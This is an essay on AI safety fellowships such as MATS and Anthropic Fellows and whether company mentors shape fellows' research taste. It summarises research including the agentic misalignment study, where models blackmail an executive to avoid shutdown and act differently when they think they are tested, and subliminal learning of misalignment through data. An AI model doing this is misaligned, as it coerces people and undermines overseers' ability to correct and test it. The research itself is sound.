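| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $6,400, plus housing and meals | Up to $16,000 in technical tracks | Varies by stream |
| Astra, empirical stream, 2026–27 | About 6 months | $8,400 | Up to $15,000 | The host organization pitches ideas, and fellow and mentor settle on one |
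| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months, with a possible extension | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | Mentors pitch ideas, which fellows choose and shape |

Astra's matching may leave fellows with less choice than the megastream did in 2025. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes pairing fellows with mentors at the start and having each fellow's host organization pitch the projects. A fellow matched with a company would hear mainly that company's project ideas. Constellation is also independent in a looser sense, since it runs Astra itself but provides services for the fellowships of two companies that might hire Astra's fellows.

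LASR Labs, a London program, has a broader mix of supervisors, who have usually come from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Apollo Research and leading British universities. Philanthropy also funds this program. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a recommended grant of £230,010.

When LASR Labs opened applications for its winter 2027 round, it had not yet announced the supervisors and expected to do so over the next couple of months. Some people may therefore have applied without knowing whether anyone from a company would be available. Because applicants have less opportunity to select a particular company's mentor, selection would be a less convincing explanation if those who worked with one later chose similar problems to that mentor. But the groups are small, and LASR Labs would need to publish how it assigns people to supervisors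 before anyone could test this properly.

### Which channels an independent host changes

An independent host makes the biggest difference to funding. MATS pays the stipend of a fellow with an Anthropic mentor, so Anthropic cannot withdraw it if the fellow and mentor fall out. MATS also provides the fellow's compute budget, so Anthropic does not have to approve the cost of each experiment.

The extension also makes fellows somewhat more independent. More than 80% of those who apply get it, and another 6 to 12 months of pay reduces the pressure to accept the first job a company offers. But MATS bases its decision partly on a double-blind review of the fellow's work and partly on the mentor's endorsement, so fellows still need to keep their mentor reasonably happy.

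The host also affects whom fellows talk to. In an older funding application, MATS described telling fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn their mentor's view of the field without adopting it uncritically. Fellows shared an office with their own stream, but MATS mixed the streams in housing and discussion groups and invited seminar speakers with opposing views. A housemate working on the mathematics of trust may be the best person to raise doubts about a company's whole approach with a fellow who has heard only that company's pitches. These practices are a sensible response to the worry about research taste, but MATS described them without giving evidence that they work. Fellows in company-run programs can also meet outside researchers.

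Admission changes less, since company staff still make the final choice. The choice of project and the weekly supervision hardly change at all.

Mentors outside the frontier developers also commonly steer projects strongly. In MATS's autumn 2026 program, the mentors of one cybersecurity stream assigned the project direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit, chose projects with its fellows based on its own research goals and their preferences. One biosecurity mentor gave fellows wide latitude to define a project, subject to the mentor's agreement. Anthropic's stream, with its pitches and trial week, gave fellows more choice than some of these. If its fellows come to think like their mentors, that alone would not show that the company's influence differed from a nonprofit's. It would be more useful to compare fellows of company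 mentors with fellows of equally forceful mentors elsewhere.

Fellows also depend largely on their mentor for references and job prospects. MATS introduces them to other employers, most visibly at a closing symposium where they present their work to people from across the field. But the person who knows a fellow's work best is still a company employee, who can recommend them for a job on another team at the same company. MATS names Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI as places where people from the stream often end up.

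The host and the companies also draw on the same small professional circle. Kidd lists among MATS's achievements that former staff went on to relaunch Astra and to manage Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety. This isn't improper and probably makes the programs run better, but a fellow who wants a view of the field from outside that circle may not get one from the host's staff.

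## What the projects and papers of fellows show

If companies influence which problems fellows study, fellows' projects should resemble the companies' research agendas more than other newcomers' projects do. Most of the projects are public, which makes them useful evidence, but a match with a company's agenda is easy to misread. Fellows may have shared the company's interests before they joined, the company may have shaped their choice of project, or much of the field may be working on the same problems.

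### What mentors offer

Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) covers MATS, SPAR (a part-time remote program), Pivotal (a London fellowship) and AI Safety Camp (which forms online project teams). Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research positions mostly without success, collected the projects and mentor streams on the programs' public lists and labelled each with research themes. He treats each project as a bet by a senior researcher, and asks where the field is betting when it trains newcomers.

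An advertised project is good evidence of what a mentor wants, but not of what a fellow would have chosen alone. Themes also overlap. A project that reads a model's internal activity to catch it lying could count as interpretability, control or oversight, and Garg had to decide many such cases. The four lists leave out Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fellowships, and Garg's question is about the whole field, not company mentors. A comparison of mentors at MATS, where company staff and others recruit from the same pool of applicants, addresses influence more directly.

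MATS labels each of the 11 mentors in Anthropic's stream by subject. Ten have the label "misalignment science" and nine have "AI control and monitoring". Five have a label for evaluations, five for robustness to attack, three for interpretability, and two for AI welfare. None has a label for theory, governance or forecasting.

OpenAI's stream is similar but a little broader. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, its main areas are scalable oversight, control, monitoring and interpretability, robustness, and security. Most fellows work on projects that fit one or two mentors' ongoing research. Some of the example projects are close to OpenAI's products, such as an automatic reviewer that approves or denies a coding agent's requests for more access. The stream also offers conceptual work on concentration of power and on automated AI research. For this work, it accepts strong writing and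 analysis in place of machine learning experience.

| Subject | Anthropic's stream | OpenAI's stream | Mentors outside the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI welfare | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Not listed | Yes, as conceptual work | Yes |
| Mathematical theory of agency and trust | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
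| International agreements and how to verify them | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Biosecurity | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The companies' mentors therefore offer a narrower range than MATS as a whole, which is unsurprising, since a hundred mentors would cover more than any two organizations. A fairer comparison is with other mentors who do experiments. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 named streams in the empirical track for the cohort starting in January 2027, against 12 in policy and governance and six in theory. Anthropic appears only in the empirical track, as do the streams led by Tomek Korbak of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. But most of the 37 belong to nonprofits, universities and government. Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute also work on control, and Apollo Research has one stream on monitoring and another on scheming, meaning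 models that secretly pursue goals of their own.

This comparison is only indicative, because streams have from one to eleven mentors, several streams appear in more than one track, and the labels are rough. Seventeen of OpenAI's 18 listed mentors have the same five labels, so somebody probably assigned them to the whole team. Still, the comparison makes a simple version of the steering argument hard to defend, since a fellow who leaves an Anthropic stream believing that control experiments are important could have learned the same thing from Redwood.

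The evidence that a mentor's agenda reaches fellows is clearer at Google DeepMind. Nanda's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. By the following summer, MATS was describing Nanda's stream in much the same terms. Fellows would identify the problems that stand between the present and a good outcome, then work on those that can be studied with today's models. One suggested topic was using interpretability to stop models from detecting that they are being tested. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's co-authors, offered a stream on comparing interpretability techniques with simpler baselines. Nanda alone has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, so a change in one company team's views soon reaches many newcomers.

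### Three papers by Anthropic fellows

Three projects from Anthropic's program serve as examples: open-source circuit tracing, agentic misalignment and subliminal learning. Anthropic features all three in its call for applications, so they are probably better than the average fellow's project and may also fit the company's priorities unusually well. Anthropic's short accounts of the projects do not include where the ideas came from. The best clues are the co-authors and their earlier work.

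The circuit tracing project followed its mentors' earlier work most closely. In March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. They applied it mainly to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose internals outsiders cannot see. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built a tool that applies the method to models anyone can download. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, were lead authors on the original research.

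The method works in several steps:

1. Replace the parts of the network that are hardest to read with a substitute made of "features", units that each tend to respond to one recognizable idea.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes on the others and on the output, and draw the strongest links as an "attribution graph".
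4. Suppress or boost a feature and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph may show a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". If suppressing the "Texas" feature makes the model stop answering "Austin", the model probably worked out the state first, instead of just recalling a link between the two cities.

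When Anthropic released the tool in May 2025, it supported versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, both very small by current standards. The graphs show only part of what a model is doing, and Anthropic's staff had reported getting satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Staff invented the method and the fellows made it usable by others, although Anthropic now credits fellows with having "introduced a new method".

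A project can follow a company's agenda closely and still be very useful to people outside it. The research question here almost certainly came from the mentors, but the result makes other researchers less dependent on Anthropic, because a doctoral student can now trace circuits without a job or fellowship there.

Agentic misalignment belongs to a type of research that Anthropic calls "model organisms". The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice as convenient stand-ins for other animals. In AI safety, researchers deliberately give a model a flaw to study how the flaw arises and whether a treatment removes it. For example, they might train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year, then check whether ordinary safety training stops this behavior. However, a flaw added on purpose may behave differently from one that develops by accident.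 In a talk called *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger describes this research as a particular focus of the team he leads at the company.

Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who also mentors fellows at MATS, were the two senior authors on the agentic misalignment study, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in June 2025. The study tested whether AI agents would harm the organization they worked for if that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to reach their goals. The term "model organism" applies loosely, if at all, because the researchers did not train a flaw into the models. They put models already in use into a situation likely to bring out bad behavior.

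In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive is having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

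The full study covered 16 models. Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reports that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to behave harmfully. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use. The high rates also come from a scenario that left the model few other options. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This difference is a reason to worry about ordinary safety tests and to avoid treating 96% as a forecast.

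Anthropic reported the blackmail in its documentation for Claude Opus 4 a month before the study came out. This and the senior authors' existing interests suggest that the question came from inside the company, though fellows may well have designed much of the experiment.

Subliminal learning is the hardest of the three to attribute to Anthropic's agenda. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, both Anthropic fellows, were joint first authors of the July 2025 paper. They asked whether a model can pass on a trait through training data unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They kept only the plain lists of numbers and trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

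Misalignment, a more serious trait, also passed from teacher to student. The researchers had a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code generate numbers, then removed those with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers do not seem to contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

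The paper also includes a mathematical result that helps explain this. In the owl example, the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step toward a preference for owls. If the student then takes a small step toward copying the teacher's outputs, on any data, that step cannot move it away from the teacher in parameter space and will generally move it closer. The proof covers only a single small step, and real training involves many, so it supports the experimental results but does not fully explain them.

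The senior authors were Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who runs the nonprofit Truthful AI. Evans and two of the other co-authors had already worked on "emergent misalignment", the finding that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave in many unrelated ways. Another co-author, Jacob Hilton, came from the Alignment Research Center. So the project, which came out of a company-run program but used mostly a competitor's models, continued a nonprofit's line of research at least as much as Anthropic's.

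### Steering or shared priorities

Fellows' work looks as it would if companies were steering it. Two of the three projects started from questions that company staff were already pursuing, and some fellows' work is directly useful to the company. Anthropic says that a fellow's method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) after seeing only a few examples became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applies to models with more dangerous capabilities.

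But an ordinary apprenticeship would produce the same pattern. Doctoral students mostly work on their supervisor's problems, and few people conclude from that alone that the university has captured them. Someone who applied to Anthropic because they were worried about deceptive models would also have been glad to get the agentic misalignment project. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what fellows wanted to study before they arrived, which papers don't record.

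Anthropic publicized the agentic misalignment study even though Claude Opus 4 tied for the highest blackmail rate among the models with published figures above. This suggests that fellows can publish results that reflect badly on the company, and that Anthropic doesn't expect them to protect its products.

I would not put too much weight on this, though.

The study found harmful behavior in models from every major developer, so Anthropic was not the only company embarrassed. Anthropic also argues publicly that advanced AI is dangerous, and a dramatic demonstration supports that argument. The results show that fellows can report bad news about the company's models, which is valuable, but not that they are free to choose what they study.

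*I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper, illustrates a different question that the agentic misalignment experiments might have addressed. It points out that those experiments test whether an agent will threaten people who are defending a company's legitimate interests, and it makes a similar criticism of most of the corporate scenarios in a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It then examines the opposite case, in which the company is breaking the law and the agent has to choose between its employer and everyone else. In that case an agent can be dangerous while remaining loyal to its employer, for example by helping an executive hide a fraud.

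People who work at a company naturally think first of an AI that betrays the company, so that second question could come later without anyone suppressing it. If mentors shape fellows' research taste in this way, fellows could report their results honestly and still miss results they should be looking for.

Influence can also spread to people who never had a company mentor. In spring 2026, SPAR listed a project by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley. It aimed to detect internal signs of the behaviors in Anthropic's agentic misalignment research and stop an agent before it acts. This would count as a university project, although a company-mentored paper inspired it. Comparing company mentors with everyone else may therefore understate how much the companies influence the field.

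The opposite mistake is possible too, since companies often take up ideas that began elsewhere. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset of 323 events across 18 research directions, finds that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. Knowing who works on what in 2026 is therefore not enough to tell who followed whose lead.

### The subjects that are missing

Theory, governance and criticism of the developers are all scarce in the companies' streams, but probably for different reasons.

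The empirical format and its four-month deadline explain the shortage of theory fairly well. MATS says theory usually takes longer than experiments to produce results, and it expects many theory fellows to keep refining their work after the program. Its theory mentors study questions such as when one learning system should trust another and how an AI system could prove that its output is correct. But theory is scarce outside the companies too. Four of MATS's six theory streams for January 2027 also appear in the empirical track.

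The format is a weaker explanation for the lack of governance research. Governance fellows at MATS have the same few weeks as other fellows and finish policy memos, regulatory comments and technical specifications. MATS's *Policy and Governance* describes streams on data center inspections, on verifying that countries comply with agreements about AI, and on how the US Congress could oversee an executive branch that uses AI heavily. None of this work requires a large computing budget.

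A division of labor probably explains much of the gap. The company staff who mentor at MATS are mostly machine learning researchers, and people interested in policy can go to GovAI or to MATS's other mentors. The companies could offer more, since OpenAI already offers conceptual projects and Anthropic has a track in economics and societal impacts. But a governance fellow at a developer would have an obvious conflict of interest when writing about how governments should regulate that company, so it may be better that most governance work happens elsewhere.

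Company interest looks like the better explanation for the lack of projects that criticize the developers. Such work can be cheap, quick and empirical. A fellow could use public documents to compare what a company promised in its safety policy with what it later published about its models, and finish in four months. Outside the companies, MATS has offered a stream on hacking real AI products to show that they are insecure, with the stated goal of forcing companies to invest in fixing the problem. AI Safety Camp (2025) hosted a project on expanding PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development of the most powerful AI. Neither of the two company streams lists anything similar.

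This can happen without censorship. Most people who think a company should stop building its main product do not work there, so they are not available to mentor, and newcomers who agree with them are unlikely to apply. A fellow might also be able to pitch such a project and find a willing mentor. A record of the ideas fellows proposed and mentors turned down would be much better evidence than a list of what mentors advertised, but neither company publishes such a record.

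### What $60,000 of compute can buy

Budgets make some questions easier to study than others, even when nobody is trying to steer fellows' research. An Anthropic fellow has about $60,000 for compute over the four-month program.

That is plenty for testing models through public APIs. If one run of an agent scenario costs ten cents, running it 100 times on each of 16 models costs $160. A fellow could test 100 variations of the scenario for $16,000 and still have almost three quarters of the budget left. Longer scenarios and more expensive models would cost more, but a fellow could still afford to change the wording, the threat or the agent's instructions many times.

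The money also pays for a lot of work on small open models. If a high-end AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $60,000 pays for 24,000 hours, or eight chips running continuously for the whole fellowship. That is enough to retrain existing models with a few billion parameters many times, to build model organisms, or to trace circuits in a model like Gemma 2. The owl experiments in the subliminal learning paper would cost well under this budget.

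The fellow's computing budget would not cover training a competitive model from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.46 million chip-hours to train the smallest model in its 2024 Llama 3.1 family, roughly 60 times the fellow's budget. A developer training on 24,000 chips would use up that budget in an hour.

Other experiments require materials that companies do not sell. To find out when a frontier model first learned to deceive its graders, a fellow would need copies of the model saved at different points in training, along with the training data and the scoring rules. A fellow with only public tools has to ask a related question, such as whether the finished model deceives graders in a test, or whether a small model can learn to do so. Both questions are worth answering, but neither answer shows what happened during the original training.

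After a few projects like this, a fellow could start working within the same constraint out of habit. She might propose three ideas, two of which need a few hundred dollars of API calls and can produce a graph within a week, while the third needs a model that nobody will give her. She reasonably drops the third. After a year of similar decisions, she may stop having ideas like it and come to think of a good question as one she can test on a released model within a week. That would be a change in research taste that no mentor intended, though nobody has measured how often it happens to fellows.

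This could also happen outside the companies. MATS gives its technical fellows a similar monthly budget and its other fellows up to $8,000, so a fellow with a nonprofit mentor faces much the same limits. Many doctoral students have far less, and a company fellowship would give them a wider choice of experiments. Access also varies between company streams. The description of OpenAI's stream at MATS includes studies that use production data to build tests, which an outsider could not do alone.

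Only the developers own the models that the remaining questions are about. A fellow who becomes interested in how a flaw emerges during frontier training can spend years approximating the answer from outside, or apply for a job at a company that has the training records.

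## What fellows and mentors report in surveys

Surveys are the simplest way to find out whether a fellowship changed what fellows think is worth studying, since their papers show only what they worked on. Almost all the published evidence comes from MATS, which has surveyed its fellows, mentors and alumni several times. Its results mostly combine fellows who had company mentors with the larger number who didn't, so they are better evidence about mentoring in general than about company mentoring.

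### How much fellows think their taste improved

The most direct measurement of research taste is now almost three years old. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that fellows rated their own taste at the start and end of the program, and that the average rose by 1.35 points on a 10-point scale. The cohort had 63 fellows, 56 of whom completed the final survey. The retrospective gives both 20 and 23 as the number of mentors.

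MATS asked fellows, "How well can you independently iterate on research direction?" It described five points on the scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs significant guidance on direction |
| 3 | Is often unsure when to stop and try something else |
| 5 | Can tell when a project is stuck, but not necessarily what would work better |
| 8 | Can usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone |
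| 10 | Could lead a research team |

The average gain is a little less than half the distance from 5 to 8, which would be impressive for ten weeks' work. But fellows had just spent those weeks trying to become better researchers and would naturally want to believe they had succeeded. MATS also had no comparison group, and people who spent the winter on research elsewhere would probably have improved too. Self-ratings can also understate improvement. Some fellows gave themselves lower scores at the end, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know, as the retrospective suggests.

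The question is also mostly about steering a project already under way, so a high score is weak evidence about the strategic side of taste, where company influence would matter most.

Fellows reported similar gains in technical depth (1.53 points) and in theory of change (1.25), their account of how their research would reduce AI risk. Their largest gain was in breadth (1.93), which MATS defined as understanding the agendas of the major alignment organizations. A score of 10 meant that a fellow could discuss any of these agendas well enough for that organization's researchers to consider them fluent. This is mildly reassuring, because a program that taught fellows only their mentor's view of the field should not produce its largest gain in breadth. However, the differences between the gains are hard to interpret because each scale had its own definitions.

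Halfway through, mentors scored fellows on the same four qualities, giving averages of 7.2 for taste, 7.4 for depth, 6.9 for breadth and 7.0 for theory of change. Mentors did this only once, so their ratings can't confirm that anyone improved. A mentor may also find it hard to distinguish good judgment from judgment that agrees with their own.

### Mentors and peers

MATS also asked fellows which part of the program had been most valuable. Of the 61 who answered, about 23 (38%) chose mentorship, about 19 chose their peers, and 15 did not pick anything.

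One fellow, who valued mentorship most, praised the mentor's advice about "preferred research directions" and expected to have done far less valuable research without it. A fellow whose mentor had successfully shaped their research would feel this way whether the mentor's directions were the best available or just the mentor's favorites. Another fellow, whose mentor knew the project only at a high level, enjoyed the intellectual freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved, so fellows don't necessarily experience steering mainly as a drawback.

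MATS surveyed its earlier alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 82% said their peers had provided a significant part or the largest part of the program's value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One alumnus said the best part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models" of experienced researchers. Another had formed a picture of the field gradually, from seminars, other mentors and conversations at parties, and found it hard to credit particular people.

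If peers matter about as much as mentors, a fellow with a nonprofit mentor can pick up a company's ideas from peers, and a skeptical housemate can weaken those ideas for a fellow with a company mentor. Comparing fellows by mentor alone would then miss part of the influence. The mentors alumni valued most had more experience and more time for their fellows, and several were safety researchers at frontier developers. Good mentoring may therefore explain some of the companies' influence.

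### What mentors hope to gain

In the winter 2023–24 survey, mentors most often said they benefited from helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects. Hiring was not among the most common answers, although one mentor, Vanessa Kosoy, reported that someone had been hired to work on Kosoy's agenda after the previous cohort.

Fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own agenda than had hoped it would. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks. 95% of mentors said that time spent on an additional fellow would have been taken from their own projects. Mentors therefore have a reason to choose projects that help their own work, whether they are employed by a company or a nonprofit. Most often, mentors shaped the fellow's project, while some assigned a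 topic or offered a list.

The retrospective doesn't separate the answers of company staff from those of other mentors, so it can't show whether company staff were more interested in finding future colleagues.

### The few results about company mentors

Mentors scored fellows on "value alignment", meaning how strongly a fellow was motivated by reducing the risk from AI. A score of 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated by this but might switch focus entirely if it became too inconvenient. In the comments on the retrospective, a MATS staff member reported that mentors at frontier developers gave an average score of 7.3, while other mentors gave 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more.

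The staff member suggested that company mentors may have been stricter, may have had more fellows with weaker motivation, or both. Another commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely. If so, this is a selection effect in which people who are less committed to safety are more likely to end up with company mentors. The ratings do not show that company mentors made anyone less committed, because nobody measured motivation before the program.

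Before the program's career fair, 23 fellows told MATS which organizations they most wanted to meet, and a commenter pointed out that the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A MATS staff member thought this largely reflected the cohort's research interests, since 44% worked on interpretability and 17% on oversight or control, subjects in which companies have leading teams. The commenter replied that people might also have chosen those subjects because they wanted to work at those companies. MATS had also selected the mentors and fellows, so it had partly shaped the cohort's interests. Asking fellows the same question before the program began would have helped to settle this.

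### Newer surveys say less about taste

MATS has continued to collect mentors' evaluations, but the later ones omit taste. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, mentors of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to early 2026 scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. A single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, which means that mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to score that fellow highly on everything. A score for taste would probably have followed the same overall impression.

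The average of the four scores stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four cohorts, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. This doesn't show that fellows stopped improving, because each cohort has different people and mentors may judge them relative to one another.

The grades for fellows' research plans hardly agree with mentors' evaluations, although a plan sets out what a fellow wants to study and why. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published anything. Either the grades are very noisy or the reviewers and mentors value different things. If they value different things, a fellow can satisfy a mentor without convincing anyone else that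 the research is worth doing.

In 2026, MATS introduced a test of research taste for applicants, which many of the empirical streams used. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants with scores. Of those who exceeded expectations, 47% later appeared in a stream's ranking of the people it wanted, compared with 12% of those who fell below expectations. This doesn't establish that the test measures taste well, because streams may have used the scores when they made their rankings.

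The test scores were almost unrelated to MATS's composite score for experience and skills (a correlation of 0.03), so the test seems to measure something that a resume doesn't. MATS currently uses it only in admissions. If fellows took a similar test when they left, MATS could measure their improvement without relying on self-assessment.

### What alumni credit

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, and asked how the program had helped them. The answers appear in an unsigned working analysis by MATS:

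| What helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

These numbers are very weak evidence. Alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS warns that those who did were more engaged and successful than average. The written summary of the analysis also describes connections and resumes as dominating the list, although skill ranks first in the table.

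The categories are also ambiguous. "Research or technical skill" could mean learning to write faster code or learning to recognize a worthwhile question. At most, the answers show that alumni credited reputation and contacts as well as learning. A mentor's reference helped a fair number of them, which supports the idea that fellows have a practical reason to stay on good terms with their mentors.

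### What employers want from fellows

Employers influence what the programs teach because programs want their fellows to find jobs. MATS sorts researchers into three types, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd. "Connectors" define new research agendas, "iterators" develop those agendas through experiments and analysis, and "amplifiers" help research teams grow.

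In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in the field. Safety teams at frontier developers had a long backlog of experiments and mostly wanted experienced iterators to work through it. Small nonprofits also wanted iterators, because most already had a founder with a big idea. MATS concluded that it should favor iterators when choosing fellows, partly because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs.

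MATS conducted another 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Employers still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experimental work. Interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. The report summarizes impressions from a small number of conversations, so it is better evidence of what employers say than of whom they will hire.

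The programs probably train execution more than independent judgment, although the evidence is indirect. The mentors' later evaluations include research execution but not taste. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year. The mentors thought 43 of 56 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get an offer from a company's safety team, and only nine could found a new research organization. In the 2025 interviews, some employers also complained that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

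Fellows rated their average gain in taste nearly as large as their gain in technical depth. Execution and taste also develop together to some extent, because running many experiments gives a person practice at deciding what to do next. But even an excellent iterator needs an agenda, and new researchers usually get one from a mentor or employer. A program can therefore leave the choice of problems to senior people without persuading fellows that those people are right. This applies to nonprofits as much as to companies, since both wanted iterators.

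One of the employers' proposals was that fellows leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers already rely heavily on references from people they know, and a standard form would make these easier to compare. It could also increase mentors' influence, because mentors would formally grade their fellows' taste, giving fellows a strong reason not to develop taste very different from their mentor's.

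### How to measure the direction of change

The main limitation of all these results is that a reported gain in taste shows how much a fellow thinks they improved, but not which problems they now prefer. For example, two fellows who both raise their self-rating from 5 to 7 would look identical in the survey, even if one had a company mentor and now thinks most theoretical work is a waste of time, while the other had a theorist as a mentor and now thinks the same of most experiments.

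To see the difference, researchers could ask fellows and mentors to rank the same research proposals before and after the program. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommends a simple version of this as practice, in which a researcher writes down a list of ideas and has a respected mentor rate each one. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he gives much the same reason as Nanda for relying on a mentor, which is that research itself gives slow feedback on taste. The exercise teaches people to predict their mentor's opinion, so the same method could measure how far they have adopted it.

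Here is an invented example with five proposals, where 1 is the most valuable:

| Proposal | Mentor | Fellow before | Fellow after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a new way to monitor AI agents | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Build an interpretability tool | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Search for new jailbreaks | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Develop a theory of trust between AI systems | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Check whether developers kept their safety promises | 5 | 2 | 5 |

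Spearman's correlation is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. It is defined as ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of proposals and d is the difference between the two ranks of each proposal. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Before the program, the squared differences between the fellow's and the mentor's ranks add up to 30, so ρ is −0.5. Afterwards they add up to 2, and ρ is 0.9. The fellow has moved almost all the way to the mentor's ranking, and the table shows which proposals the fellow now ranks lower.

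A real study would need more proposals and some comparisons:

1. Before fellows hear any project pitches, they rank 40 short, anonymous proposals by how much each would reduce the risk from AI if someone did it well. The proposals include subjects that company mentors rarely offer.
2. Their mentors rank the same proposals, and so does a panel of experienced researchers from universities, nonprofits and government.
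3. Near-miss applicants do the same exercise.
4. Everyone ranks a second, similar set when the program ends, and a third set a year later.

The panel helps separate general learning from the influence of one mentor. If a fellow's agreement with the mentor rises from 0.30 to 0.55 while agreement with the panel rises from 0.20 to 0.35, much of the change may come from the fellow becoming better informed. The extra 0.10 is movement toward that mentor in particular. Near-miss applicants would show how much opinion had shifted across the field in the same months, for example because of an influential new paper. To find a company effect, researchers would then compare fellows of company mentors with fellows of outside mentors who work on the same subjects.

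With 40 proposals, chance alone could easily move one fellow's correlation by 0.2, so individual results would mean little. An average over a hundred fellows would be much more precise, though less precise than if the fellows were independent, because many share a mentor. MATS's cohorts are large enough to try this, and Anthropic's may be too if several are combined.

Even a clear shift toward the mentor's preferences would not prove that the fellow's taste had become worse, because experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are best, and sometimes the mentor will be right. The test would show how the fellow's preferences had changed, and people could then argue about whether the change was good.

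Fellows might also give the answers they think their mentor wants, particularly if they hope for a job. An outside organization should run the test and withhold individual answers from mentors and companies. It should ask fellows in a separate question which proposal they would choose for their own next project, since someone can believe a problem is important and still avoid it for the sake of their career. A year later, it could compare those answers with what each former fellow was working on.

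## What placement records show about hiring by the companies

Fellows' later jobs are easier to check than their views, and are directly relevant to whether the programs are mainly a way of recruiting. But Anthropic and MATS mostly publish percentages without the underlying counts, and those percentages often describe different groups of people.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Four versions of Anthropic's results appeared within a year:

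| Date | Hiring | Publication | Fellows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% joined full-time | 80% published papers | First cohort |
| January 2026 | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers | "Previous cohorts" |
| June 2026 | 25% to 50% received a full-time offer | Over 80% produced papers | Previous cohorts for offers, first cohort for papers |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 35% joined full-time | Over 65% published work | Past cohorts for hiring, apparently all fellows for publication |

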